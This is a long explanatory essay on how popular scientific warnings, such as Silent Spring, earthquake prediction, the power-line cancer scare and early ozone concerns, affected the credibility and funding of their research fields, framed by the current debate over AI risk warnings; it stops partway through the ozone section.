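# Did popular warnings help or hurt the scientific credibility of earlier risk fields?

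## How a public warning can help or harm a research field

A popular warning is a book, article, film, broadcast or public statement that warns a general audience of a serious danger on scientific grounds. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans would thin the ozone layer, and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues warned that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" of severe cooling. Each of these dangers had, or soon acquired, a risk field, meaning the researchers, institutions and funders devoted to studying that one danger.

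People disagree about whether such warnings help a risk field, partly because one warning can have opposite effects. It can bring the field money and attention from officials while losing the author the respect of colleagues, as many believe happened to Sagan. People are now having the same argument about artificial intelligence. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A month later, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, 72% of whom wanted AI safety research to get more priority. That survey question measured support for the research, whereas Ball was writing about whether to believe the forecasts.

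### Credibility and legitimacy

Credibility is how much an audience believes the claims of a scientist or a field. It can differ between the public, fellow scientists, funders and officials. Legitimacy is acceptance that a field is proper science and deserves funding, posts and a hearing. People who doubt a field's conclusions can still accept it as legitimate.

Earthquake prediction gained public support and lost scientific credibility within about fifteen years. In 1973 the geophysicist Christopher Scholz and two colleagues proposed a theory to explain changes observed shortly before earthquakes. If the theory was right, those changes were true precursors and could be used to predict earthquakes. Scholz (1997) recalls in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?* that the world's media and the scientific literature both hailed practical prediction as close at hand. In 1975 the Chinese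 government announced that it had predicted a magnitude 7.5 earthquake and evacuated the city of Haicheng in time. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, with initial funding of about $60–70 million a year, according to Lisa Wald's *Program History*.

Earthquake prediction fared much worse among seismologists. An earthquake that nobody had predicted killed 250,000 people in Tangshan, China, in 1976, and tests in California for one of the theory's precursors were negative. Prediction never accounted for more than 20% of the US Geological Survey's part of the programme. The number of researchers pursuing it dwindled under what Scholz calls "unusually severe peer criticism". By the early 1990s, according to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*, prediction was no longer a separate line in the Survey's budget.

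Charles Richter, the senior figure of American seismology, used to say that only "fools and charlatans" try to predict earthquakes. Scholz points out that this goes further than scepticism, because it denies that prediction is a valid subject for science. Richter was rejecting the legitimacy of the research itself, whereas a colleague who thinks a particular forecast is wrong doubts only that forecast's credibility.

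Scholz helped to write the theory, so he is not a neutral source, and the failed tests would probably have driven some researchers away even without publicity. The 1977 programme became the main financial support for earthquake studies in the United States, so the excitement over prediction may have helped the rest of seismology more than it helped the researchers working on prediction.

### Routes to help and routes to harm

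A warning helps a field first by drawing public attention, which gives officials a reason to order an inquiry. Whatever the inquiry concludes, it tends to give the field some legitimacy, because a government has treated the question as worth investigating. Research funding may follow and attract researchers, who need grants and posts before they can commit their careers to a subject.

Some of the firmest evidence linking public pressure to research funding comes from medicine. Rachel Kahn Best, in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that patients' advocacy organisations shifted the distribution of US federal research funds. Advocacy also led officials to compare diseases using common measures. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, an analysis of lobbying over rare diseases, found that lobbying was associated with stronger political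 support. Patients' groups lobby for years, though, while a book or film may hold attention for a few months, so these studies show that public pressure can affect research funding but provide little evidence of how much effect a single warning has.

A false alarm, meaning a public warning of a specific event that then does not happen, can harm a research field. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur says the harms include wasted money, needless fright, lost credibility for regulators, and a weaker response to the next risk. Harm can occur even when the scientist did not make the failed forecast. In 1965 the seismologist Frank Press published an article with the word "prediction" in its title, and many readers took it for a promise to predict earthquakes within ten years. Wald writes that the misunderstanding has "plagued" seismology ever since. In *When an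 AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) worries about the same kind of misreading today. A former researcher at the AI company Anthropic said that many of the technology's own builders think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Once others repeat the remark without the "could", it becomes a forecast with a deadline, and the field can be proved wrong when the deadline passes.

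A field also suffers when the public knows it through one person or one policy. The person's errors and manner then count against everyone in the field. If the research seems to exist to justify a ban or a treaty, opponents of that policy have a reason to attack the research. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite leaked documents in which regulated companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to cast doubt on hazards linked to their products. This is a clear case of backlash, meaning organised or sustained opposition to a warning that targets its evidence, its author, its field or the policy it supports. A critical review in a journal does not count as backlash, because it is part of ordinary science.

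Party division does similar damage, because whether officials listen to a field then depends on which party holds office. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a 2025 feature on AI safety advocates, credits them with helping to shape the Biden administration's AI policy. It also quotes Trump administration officials who declared the "doomer narratives" wrong after one new model disappointed its users.

Finally, a public warning can harm a field by breaking the norm that other specialists should examine a claim before it reaches the public, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "organized skepticism". A researcher who goes to the newspapers first may lose standing even if the claim is right.

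### "Neither complacency nor panic"

This expectation became an established stance among American scientists and officials, who had a stock phrase for it. The historian Gabriel Henderson (2020), in *Between complacency and panic*, traces it to civil defence in the 1950s. Officials under President Eisenhower drew on social research about extreme emotion and concluded that hysteria would stop citizens from acting sensibly in a nuclear attack and that complacency would stop them from preparing for one. Scientists adopted the same language. When the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in 1958 to measure how much strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, had entered people's bodies, he wanted the results to reach the public without interpretations that might cause "either complacency or fear".

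In 1973 Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the physicist Alexander Zucker titled an article on environmental problems "Between complacency and panic". Frank Press, the seismologist associated with the misread 1965 article, brought a version of the phrase into climate policy in July 1977, when he was President Carter's science adviser. He told Carter that the threat of climate change was real and urgent and could become catastrophic, but that the next decade left time to build a scientific consensus. He recommended a policy "neither complacent nor panicky". An Academy report published that month took a similar position, which Academy officials compared to a yellow traffic light when they explained it to reporters.

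In practice, warnings were often followed only by more research funding. It is hard to credit loud warnings alone for this, since a quiet memo and a cautious report also helped keep climate science funded.

In *Raising the Alarm*, Henderson (2014) studied five people who held this view: Handler, Press, the climatologist Helmut Landsberg, the physicist S. Fred Singer, and Philip Abelson, who edited the journal *Science*. They had watched public trust in science fall during the Vietnam War, as critics exposed universities' military work and government secrecy about radiation. They feared that the public could no longer tell experts from charlatans, and that each exaggerated claim made this worse. They complained about "advocates", who used their scientific standing to promote policies based on personal values. They complained more bitterly about "prophets of doom", who they believed left out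 uncertainties to frighten people.

At least one public warning proved embarrassing. In the mid-1960s two geophysicists, Lloyd Berkner and L. C. Marshall, suspected that industrial waste might harm the marine microorganisms that produce much of the world's oxygen. The chemistry seemed sound in theory, but nobody had measured global oxygen levels. Researchers then measured them, and those who had already raised the alarm turned out to have spoken too soon.

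Critics inside and outside the Carter administration answered that delay was itself a decision, whose consequences future generations would have to live with. Greenhouse gases build up, so waiting for certainty makes the problem harder to solve. Moderate language also suited people with different aims. President Nixon claimed a "sensible middle ground between the Cassandras and the Pollyannas" in 1973 while, as Henderson notes, he was privately growing hostile to environmental interests. Henderson calls the scientists' own position a "partisan middle ground" because their letters show strong feelings about environmentalists, despite their dispassionate public manner. Singer, one of the five, conceded part of the point in 1982, when he wrote that the middle view is not necessarily correct and that, more often than not, an extreme view had proved right.

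Moderate official assessments could also differ from what specialists thought. *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, a history of the physicist William Nierenberg's part in the climate debate, describes how an official US committee in the early 1980s challenged an emerging consensus among climate scientists that warming of 2–3°C would have serious effects.

Later critics have argued that restraint distorts the science as well as its presentation. The climate scientist James Hansen warned in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that excessive caution could "lock in future disasters". In *The Scientist as Sentinel*, published in Limn, the historian Naomi Oreskes reports that she and her colleagues found climate scientists had systematically underestimated the threat. They think this happens because scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one, a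 habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, cautious estimates are biased too, and a field that prizes calm may lose credibility when events turn out worse than it forecast.

Reassuring the public can also damage scientists' credibility. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their assessment of the danger before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though higher courts later overturned most of the convictions. One defence lawyer predicted that experts would "cry wolf when in doubt" and become less and less credible. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought no formula could settle "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He wrote that each scientist must decide, and hoped that this meant being both (quoted in Judith Curry, 2011, *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate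 Change*).

### Five questions, and two problems with the answers

Warnings from different decades are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each. What did the warning claim, and how certain were scientists at the time? What research funding was available before and after it? What did the first official assessment conclude? Who were the critics, and did they attack the evidence, the author, the field or the policy? How well does current evidence support the claim?

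During the American scare over power lines and cancer, a journalist's public warning was far stronger than an early research finding. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children who lived near power lines or substations in the Denver area were 1.5 times as likely as expected to develop leukaemia. In March 1990, in a clip preserved by Retro Report, the journalist Paul Brodeur said on national television that the fields from power lines were "extremely hazardous to human health".

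Federal research on the subject then had a budget of $3 million, according to Microwave News (1990). In 1992 Congress authorised a five-year programme of $65 million, half of it to come from outside the federal government. A National Academies committee estimated that the programme spent about $41 million and funded 54 investigators for biological research. The committee added that the federal energy department, an industry institute and several utilities already supported a major research effort before 1992, so the programme may not have been the large increase people expected.

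The Academy's assessment came out in October 1996, after a 16-member panel had spent three years reviewing more than 500 studies. Physics Today's *Research Council Panel Tries to End Controversy Linking EMFs with Cancer* (1997) quotes the panel's conclusion that there was "no conclusive and consistent evidence" of harm from ordinary exposure at home. The panel did accept a weak statistical link between childhood leukaemia and living near transmission lines, without knowing the cause, and three members said publicly that the debate was far from over. Physicists had meanwhile attacked both the evidence and the cost of the response. William Bennett of Yale called the dangers "exaggerated beyond reason" but still thought some research should continue, so he roughly treated the field as legitimate but not credible. Mazur lists the claim among the warnings that research has failed to support.

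The dates also make it hard to say what a warning caused. Brodeur's book appeared in 1993, a year after Congress had authorised the programme. He appeared on television one day after a congressional hearing at which the chairman called for doubling or tripling the research budget. Warnings tend to appear when concern is already rising, and that concern may prompt the author, the broadcaster and the legislator alike. Concern does not rise only because knowledge improves. Mazur (1996) doubted that better science alone could explain how fearful many Americans had become of chemicals and radiation by the 1980s. Crediting a warning with new funding requires at least the funding trend before it appeared, and preferably an official who names the warning as a reason.

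The other difficulty is selection, because people mostly remember the warnings that came true and the ones that failed spectacularly. Mazur tried to avoid this by studying 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings promoted through unusual efforts to win news coverage were no more or less likely to be valid. Reports of normal research at recognised institutions were valid more often than alarms from government agents or citizens' groups, and isolated warnings were valid more often than those that arrived amid other health scares. *Silent Spring* fits neither pattern, since Carson wrote as a citizen, for readers who remembered a false alarm about herbicide on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Even this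 sample leaves out the warnings that nobody noticed, because all 31 cases had become public controversies.

Lists of false alarms have the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, most of them from a few books, and checked each against later scientific reviews. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive: the 1976 US response to swine flu, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. Because that definition requires government action, the count excludes warnings that frightened the public but led to no regulation, though these could still have damaged their field's credibility.

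## Silent Spring and the dispute over pesticides

DDT is an insecticide that armies began using near the end of the Second World War to kill the lice and mosquitoes that spread typhus and malaria. American farmers adopted it after the war, along with related chemicals such as dieldrin and heptachlor. Several of these insecticides, known as chlorinated hydrocarbons, stay toxic in soil for years.

Rachel Carson, a biologist who spent sixteen years at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, read her colleagues' reports on DDT in 1945 and offered Reader's Digest an article about it. The magazine turned her down, and she became famous for her books about the sea instead. By the time she returned to pesticides in the late 1950s, other people were worried too. Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, describes two huge aerial spraying campaigns that the Department of Agriculture began in 1957, one against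 the fire ant and one against the gypsy moth. Fish and birds died after the fire ant spraying, farmers and conservationists protested, and Long Island residents went to court over the gypsy moth campaign. A scare over herbicide on cranberries followed in 1959.

The New Yorker printed a condensed version of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in three issues in June 1962. That July, *The Chemicals Around Us* (1962), an editorial in the trade magazine Chemical Week, advised manufacturers that they could not lightly dismiss the articles as "the work of a crank". By mid-August Carson had received more than 400 letters from admirers. At a press conference on 29 August, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he had told federal agencies to look more closely at pesticides. Kennedy replied that they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". According to the Environment &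 Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*, he also asked a panel of his Science Advisory Committee to investigate her claims.

The book went on sale in late September and stayed on the bestseller lists into 1963. On 3 April 1963 CBS broadcast a television report on the dispute. Between 10 and 15 million people watched it, many of whom had not read the book. The next day Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings. On 15 May Kennedy released *Use of Pesticides* (1963), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. The hearings opened on 16 May, and Carson testified on 4 June.

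Pesticide law changed slowly. In 1964 Congress abolished "protest registration", under which a manufacturer could keep selling a pesticide that the Department of Agriculture had refused to approve. In 1969 a federal commission under the food scientist Emil Mrak recommended that the country give up DDT within two years, except where human health or welfare required it. President Nixon's administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. In 1972 Congress gave the agency control of pesticides, and the agency ended nearly all use of DDT in the United States.

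Kennedy's answer to the reporter closely links the 1963 inquiry to the book. The ban is harder to credit to Carson. She had died in 1964, and in the years just before the ban, an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, a fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland and the first Earth Day all pushed politicians to act on pollution.

### Carson's claims and the evidence for them

Carson argued that pesticides persist, spread, become more concentrated in animals along food chains, and endanger people, and that insects become resistant to them. She drew on other scientists' studies and did no new experiments.

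The evidence for persistence was already strong. Kennedy's panel reported that researchers had found DDT in the oil of fish living far out at sea, and in most of the country's major rivers. Americans who did not work with the chemical carried an average of 12 parts per million in their body fat. Nobody has overturned the claim that DDT persists. Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, cite a 1997 review in which 99.5% of the US population still had detectable traces of DDE, DDT's main breakdown product.

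DDT and its relatives can build up along food chains because they dissolve in fat. An animal stores much of the pesticide it eats, and a predator takes in what all its prey have stored. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of TDE, a close relative of DDT, while plankton contained 5 parts per million and fish had hundreds to thousands of parts per million in their fat. Grebes that ate the fish died, although the residues in their fat were somewhat lower than in the fish. In Wisconsin and Michigan, earthworms fed on leaves from elms that towns had sprayed with DDT, and robins died after eating the worms.

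Later research strengthened this part of Carson's case. She had written about birds that failed to breed, but she could not have known about the thinning of eggshells. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that peregrine falcon eggshells had become thinner since the late 1940s, and other researchers traced the thinning to DDE. Krupke and colleagues list thin shells, broken eggs and dead embryos among the established effects on predatory birds, whereas chickens and their relatives are largely insensitive.

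Resistance was just as well documented. When farmers spray a field, the few insects that can survive the poison leave most of the offspring, so each generation is harder to kill. The panel counted more than 100 established pests that had become resistant to at least one chemical, and warned that malaria mosquitoes could become resistant too.

Carson told her editor that harm to people was her most important theme, but her evidence was weakest there. She wrote that the parallel between chemicals and radiation was "exact and inescapable", and that no level of contact with a carcinogen was safe. Acute poisoning was beyond dispute, since misuse of pesticides killed about 150 Americans a year, roughly half of them children. The effects of small doses over many years were less clear. A few volunteers had swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for months, and researchers who watched them for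 18 months saw no apparent ill effects. Rats fed low doses of DDT developed liver changes but no tumours. Dieldrin looked worse, because mice that ate it at 10 parts per million developed liver tumours four times as often as usual.

Whether DDT causes cancer in humans has been unsettled for decades. In 2007, Krupke and colleagues found "no unequivocal epidemiological evidence" that DDT poses a cancer risk. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans", a category it uses when the human evidence is limited. Carson was right that nobody had shown these exposures to be safe, but she wrote about human cancer with more confidence than the data allowed.

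### What the 1963 report endorsed and left open

Kennedy's panel had nine members, including the director of an agricultural experiment station, an educator from the Massachusetts Audubon Society, and James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA. Frank Press, the seismologist who later recommended a "neither complacent nor panicky" climate policy, sat on the parent committee.

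The panel began by saying that pesticide use "must be continued" to protect food supplies and control disease, and that residues in food sold across state lines were low. But its recommendations went a long way towards Carson's position. It called for an "orderly reduction" in the use of persistent pesticides, with the eventual goal of eliminating the toxic ones. As a first step, it suggested that federal agencies restrict the widespread use of persistent insecticides except against insects that carry disease. It also wanted officials to be able to restrict a use if they had "reasonable doubt" about its safety.

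Some of the panel's sharpest criticism concerned how the government judged safety. The Food and Drug Administration normally set the legal limit for a residue at one hundredth of the lowest dose that affected the most sensitive test animal. For dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor epoxide and chlordane, the agency had set limits even though nobody had found a dose with no effect. The panel also judged that the Agriculture Department's campaigns had failed to eradicate the gypsy moth, the fire ant and two beetles. It proposed that the department try to control such pests instead, which required less poison over a smaller area.

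Scientists still did not know whether small doses of pesticides harm people over a lifetime. The panel noted that they had done few systematic studies of workers exposed to pesticides, and that results for DDT could not predict the effects of other compounds. It asked for surveys of pesticide levels in human tissue and breast milk, a monitoring network for air, water, soil and wildlife, and breeding tests over at least two generations of animals. It also wanted to know how pesticides interact with common drugs such as sedatives. To find people who could do this work, it proposed grants for training and basic research in toxicology and ecology. The proposal gave both sciences a claim to federal money whether or not Carson was right about cancer.

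The panel credited Carson by name, writing that people had been "generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides" before her book. Carson called the report a vindication of her main arguments, and her publisher used it in advertisements. Daniel Greenberg, a reporter for the journal *Science*, also called it a "fairly thorough-going vindication" of her thesis, but added that critics could justifiably accuse her of going beyond scientific knowledge to shock her readers. The columnist Joseph Alsop compared the report to an old lady lecturing a drunk and was disappointed that it did not go further.

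The assessment therefore made Carson more credible to the press and officials, but it left her most frightening claim unproved. Mart points out that people could accept the assessment's case against misusing pesticides and still think modern farming needed chemicals.

### Research money before and after

Congress authorised research into the effects of pesticides on fish and wildlife in 1958, four years before *Silent Spring*, and the following year it voted $2,565,000 annually for the work. That figure was still the legal maximum in March 1965, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Request Removal of Ceiling on Pesticide Research Program* (1965). Almost two and a half years after Carson's book came out, the law still allowed no more money for the programme closest to her evidence on birds and fish, though President Johnson had just asked for the limit to be removed. A statement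 in a 1968 U.S. Senate hearing on continuing the programme alluded to how tragic a "Silent Spring" would be, so her title was still useful to the programme's supporters.

The Department of Agriculture stood to gain much more. In July 1964 Kermit Gordon, the federal budget director, requested an extra $29 million for the department's work on pesticide residues, as the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Agriculture Appropriations for 1965* (1964) records. This would raise the department's requested total for pesticide research, education and regulation from $40 million to $69 million. Gordon wrote that the programme resulted from the department's study of the 1963 report.

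| Additional research by the Agricultural Research Service | Amount requested |
|---|---:|
| Biological and other non-chemical controls, including resistant crops | $6,575,000 |
| Less persistent chemicals and better ways to apply them | $2,080,000 |
| Basic research on pests, plants and animals | $1,880,000 |
| Toxicology and the fate of pesticides | $1,665,000 |

More than half of this $12.2 million was for the kind of alternatives that Carson recommended in her last chapter. The toxicology money was for livestock, soil, water and the nutritional quality of food, so it would have done little to settle whether pesticides caused long-term harm to people.

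According to the documents, Kennedy ordered the inquiry after reading the New Yorker extracts from the book, and Gordon asked for the money because of the inquiry's report. Few popular warnings can be linked so clearly to a request for funding, though a request is weaker evidence than a vote by Congress. There were also other pressures. The panel noted that the department had been moving towards more selective methods for several years, and officials told Congress that growing insect resistance was partly responsible. Gordon's letter also sought $800,000 to investigate large fish kills in the lower Mississippi, which would have needed attention even without Carson's book.

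A smaller programme shows the change more clearly. In 1962 the government spent about $20 million on spraying campaigns covering more than 4 million acres, but provided no money to monitor their environmental effects as they took place. Congress provided $125,000 to start this monitoring in the fiscal year that began in July 1963, and the administration requested $420,000 more a year later.

Entomologists' research changed over a longer period. Krupke and colleagues sorted articles in the *Journal of Economic Entomology* by subject and found that 35.2% were about chemical control in 1962, compared with 19.1% in 1982 and 2.7% in 2002. Articles on biological control rose from 4.4% to 14% over the forty years. The decline in chemical control articles partly reflects the publisher's launch of a separate periodical in 1976, which took many routine insecticide tests. The historian John Perkins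 argued that entomology would have changed without Carson, because insecticide resistance and the loss of pests' natural enemies were making the old methods fail.

### Threats, publicity and parody

Velsicol, the only maker of chlordane and heptachlor, threatened to sue the New Yorker. It also wrote to Carson's publisher, Houghton Mifflin, suggesting that she might belong to a communist plot to reduce the food supply of the United States and western Europe. When the National Audubon Society considered printing extracts, Velsicol told the society to think of people with "wives and children to feed".

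The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, the manufacturers' trade body, hired a public relations firm and spent more than $250,000 on its campaign against *Silent Spring*. It warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising. It also helped distribute a brochure called "How to Answer Rachel Carson". The American Medical Association referred doctors to the trade body for information about the effects of pesticides on patients, and Carson objected that doctors should be reading medical literature. Manufacturers also paid for research on the ozone layer in the later dispute over spray cans.

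Carson's book opened with a fable about a town where pesticides had silenced the birds. In October 1962 Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of a parody, "The Desolate Year", which described famine and disease in a country without pesticides. Robert White-Stevens, an executive at American Cyanamid, made the same argument on CBS, warning of a return to the Dark Ages. Mart writes that he seemed abrasive beside the calm Carson and that the programme increased distrust of the industry. *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, on the Environment & Society Portal, describes an October 1963 cartoon in the magazine Farm Chemicals that showed three industry witnesses with a witch on a broomstick behind them.

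The Department of Agriculture opposed Carson less openly. It said publicly that it shared her concern about the misuse of chemicals, but privately gave material against her to the trade associations and state farm advisers.

Much of this backlash seems to have given the book more publicity. Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, reports that Robert Roland, a later president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, thought the industry had made a mistake by not engaging properly with Carson. The opposition had more success after the law changed. In 1975, farm groups and manufacturers fought in Congress over the transfer of pesticide control from the Secretary of Agriculture to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *FIFRA Amendment*.

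### Scientific criticism and personal attack

Some scientists criticised the book carefully. A reviewer named Davis checked 23 of Carson's more striking examples and figures in 1964 and found the facts "essentially correct", but objected that she had chosen them selectively, sometimes stretched their meaning, and left out the successes of pesticides in farming and public health. The ecologist LaMont Cole called the book highly partisan but thought its errors few and trivial. He defended the imbalance, arguing that the public had heard only the other side. An editorial in *Archives of Internal Medicine* complained that she quoted statistics without explaining how they were collected.

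Carson was also unfair to some of her opponents. She suggested that money from chemical companies had compromised leading entomologists, but she published no evidence that it had altered their results, and Krupke and colleagues know of no study showing that it did. Her biographer Linda Lear thought she underestimated the time and cost of developing biological controls, and the risk to farmers who gave up cheap chemicals to try them.

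Other reviewers attacked Carson herself. In October 1962 Chemical & Engineering News, the American Chemical Society's weekly, printed *Silence, Miss Carson*, a review by the biochemist William Darby (1962). Darby reasonably pointed out that the town in the book's opening fable does not exist. He then attacked her credentials and advised scientists to read the book to learn how ignorant writers on the subject were. The nutritionist Fredrick Stare saw no evidence in the book that justified calling her a scientist. Carson had a master's degree in zoology and had worked for years as a government biologist. Other critics called her hysterical or sentimental, often in terms that drew attention to her sex.

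The organised backlash against Silent Spring overlapped with its scientific review. The Manufacturing Chemists' Association and the Nutrition Foundation, which was backed by 54 food and chemical companies, reprinted and distributed Darby's and Stare's reviews. Darby was also a member and former chair of the National Academy of Sciences' Food Protection Committee, so readers had reason to take his review as the official scientific view.

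The Academy's reports on pesticides and wildlife were another source of dispute. Carson charged in her speeches that people from chemical companies and trade bodies had written a reassuring Academy report. *Scientist as Messenger, a Brief History*, which the biologist Sandra Steingraber wrote for an environmental advocacy group, repeats the charge approvingly and says that no Academy members wrote the report. *Walter H. Larrimer*, from the history of science teaching site SHiPS, supports a narrower complaint. It says that the executive secretary of the Academy's committee on pest control and wildlife was the head of insect control at the Department of Agriculture, whose spraying was in question. That was a conflict of interest, though it does not show that the committee's findings were wrong.

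Carson also had ties to some of the scientists who supported her. In the acknowledgements of *Silent Spring* (reproduced by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), she named people who had helped her, including Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute and the ecologist Frank Egler. Hueper later told Ribicoff's committee that too many cancer-causing pesticides were on open sale, and Egler became one of her fiercest defenders.

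At the same hearings, industry witnesses treated the lack of evidence of harm as reassuring. *The Pest-Ridden Spring* (1963), a report in Time magazine, quotes the testimony of Mitchell Zavon, a public health official who also advised Shell Chemical. He said that twenty years of looking had found no subtle long-term effects on people, although Kennedy's panel had just reported that few people had looked for them.

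The Entomological Society of America avoided the argument. It never reviewed *Silent Spring* in its publications, and its 1962 annual meeting opened with a talk by a public relations consultant. In 1963 its public information committee reported "no statistical change" in surveys of public opinion on the need for insect control or insecticides. The society had an interest in that finding, but the finding fits the moderate way many newspapers presented the book. Entomologists nonetheless felt that they had lost standing, while the book strengthened the case for funding ecology. Two historians of the profession wrote that the public suddenly saw entomologists as allies of corporate giants and "poisoners of robins".

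### Bookchin, Rudd and the value of fame

A few months before *Silent Spring*, the radical writer Murray Bookchin published *Our Synthetic Environment* under the pen name Lewis Herber. He also warned about pesticides as part of a wider attack on food additives, radiation, pollution and modern city life. The book attracted little attention and provoked no industry campaign on the scale of the one against Carson.

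The zoologist Robert Rudd is a closer comparison. In 1964, after great difficulty finding a publisher, he published *Pesticides and the Living Landscape*, a book for scientists that reached the same conclusions as Carson. Egler thought it "damning" that Carson's critics mostly ignored Rudd, whose professional standing and style they could not attack. But Egler was a partisan, and the critics may have ignored Rudd because companies had much less to fear from a book that few voters would read, and by 1964 were already fighting over its conclusions in Congress.

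Carson already had a large readership from her bestseller *The Sea Around Us*. The New Yorker serialized *Silent Spring* over three issues, and the Book-of-the-Month Club brought it to towns without a bookshop. She used emotional language and a simple idea, that people were poisoning a natural balance they were part of. Bookchin asked his readers to question a whole way of life, whereas Carson wrote that she did not contend that "chemical insecticides must never be used".

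Carson also prepared for attack. While being treated for cancer, she sought comments on her drafts from a wide group of specialists (Library of America, 2018). Her agent, expecting opponents to call her a crackpot, sent advance proofs to scientists and public figures. *Silent Spring* (Carson, 1962) devotes more than fifty pages to its principal sources. One Massachusetts newspaper approved of her relying on medical journals and government bulletins rather than quoting organic gardeners. After publication, Carson told an audience that a reporter had found that everyone at two county farm offices in Pennsylvania disapproved of the book without having read it.

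Carson's fame probably explains much of the difference in attention, since warnings about DDT had appeared in Harper's, Time and the New Yorker as early as 1945 without starting a national argument. Her sourcing mattered more once the argument had begun, because hostile readers could check her facts and find most of them sound. But the three books also differed in timing, publisher and breadth, so comparing them cannot show how much fame and sourcing each contributed.

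Carson's moderation had a drawback. Mart argues that her supporters' emphasis on the "misuse" of pesticides implied that there was a proper use, which industry readily promised. Regulators eventually banned eight of the twelve pesticides that *Silent Spring* mentions most often, yet total farm use of pesticides had doubled by 1994.

### DDT and malaria

As early as 1963, Parke Brinkley, president of the manufacturers' trade association, told the Senate that restricting pesticides would bring back malaria. Later critics blamed Carson personally. In the 2000s the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, ran a website blaming her "false alarm" for malaria that still afflicted millions of people. These critics argued that her book led to the 1972 ban, that the ban spread abroad, and that poor countries lost their cheapest defence against mosquitoes.

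The dates do not fit well with the claim that the American ban on DDT hindered malaria control. The World Health Organization gave up its campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide in 1969, three years before the ban, as costs rose and mosquitoes became resistant. The ban applied to use within the United States, where malaria was already rare, and American companies could still make DDT for export. The 2001 Stockholm Convention, which restricts persistent pollutants, allows countries to use DDT against insects that carry disease. Krupke and colleagues noted in 2007 that health workers in many parts of the world were still spraying it inside houses.

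Carson's defenders also point out that she warned about resistance in disease-carrying insects. Heavy spraying of crops exposes mosquitoes to the same chemicals and helps resistant ones multiply, so limiting DDT on farms can keep it effective longer in houses. Kennedy's panel and the Mrak commission both made exceptions for public health.

South Africa provides better evidence for the critics. It stopped spraying houses with DDT in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids, another class of insecticide. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids returned, malaria cases rose several-fold, and the country went back to DDT in 2000. Environmental pressure against DDT, including some aid donors' reluctance to pay for it, may have caused deaths in places like this. But blaming Carson for those deaths holds her responsible for a policy that went further than her book. The larger death totals also assume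 that DDT would have kept working wherever governments stopped using it.

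## The 1974 warning about spray cans and the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 50 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. Americans first argued in public about damage to this layer during a dispute over supersonic airliners, a few years before anyone suspected spray cans.

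### Supersonic airliners and James McDonald

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic airliner. The project cost nearly a billion dollars over eight years. Most of the opposition concerned noise and cost, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s. In 1964 aviation officials subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, and only 73% of the residents polled afterwards felt they could learn to tolerate them. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements opposing the project on economic grounds.

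Ozone became an issue late in the debate over supersonic aircraft. In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the federal Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that 500 of these aircraft could raise the water content of the stratosphere by 50 to 100%, and that the extra water vapour would destroy some of the ozone there. An aide to Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition to the aircraft, thought Train's testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to an idea that people had dismissed as a scare story.

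James McDonald, a scientist at the University of Arizona, also took up the cause, and in March 1971 he testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Appropriations. Lambright (2005) recounts in *NASA and the Environment* that McDonald's credibility was easy to attack because he was also interested in unidentified flying objects and the possibility that they came from other planets. It was easier to mock these views than to check his calculations, even though the views had no bearing on the chemistry of ozone.

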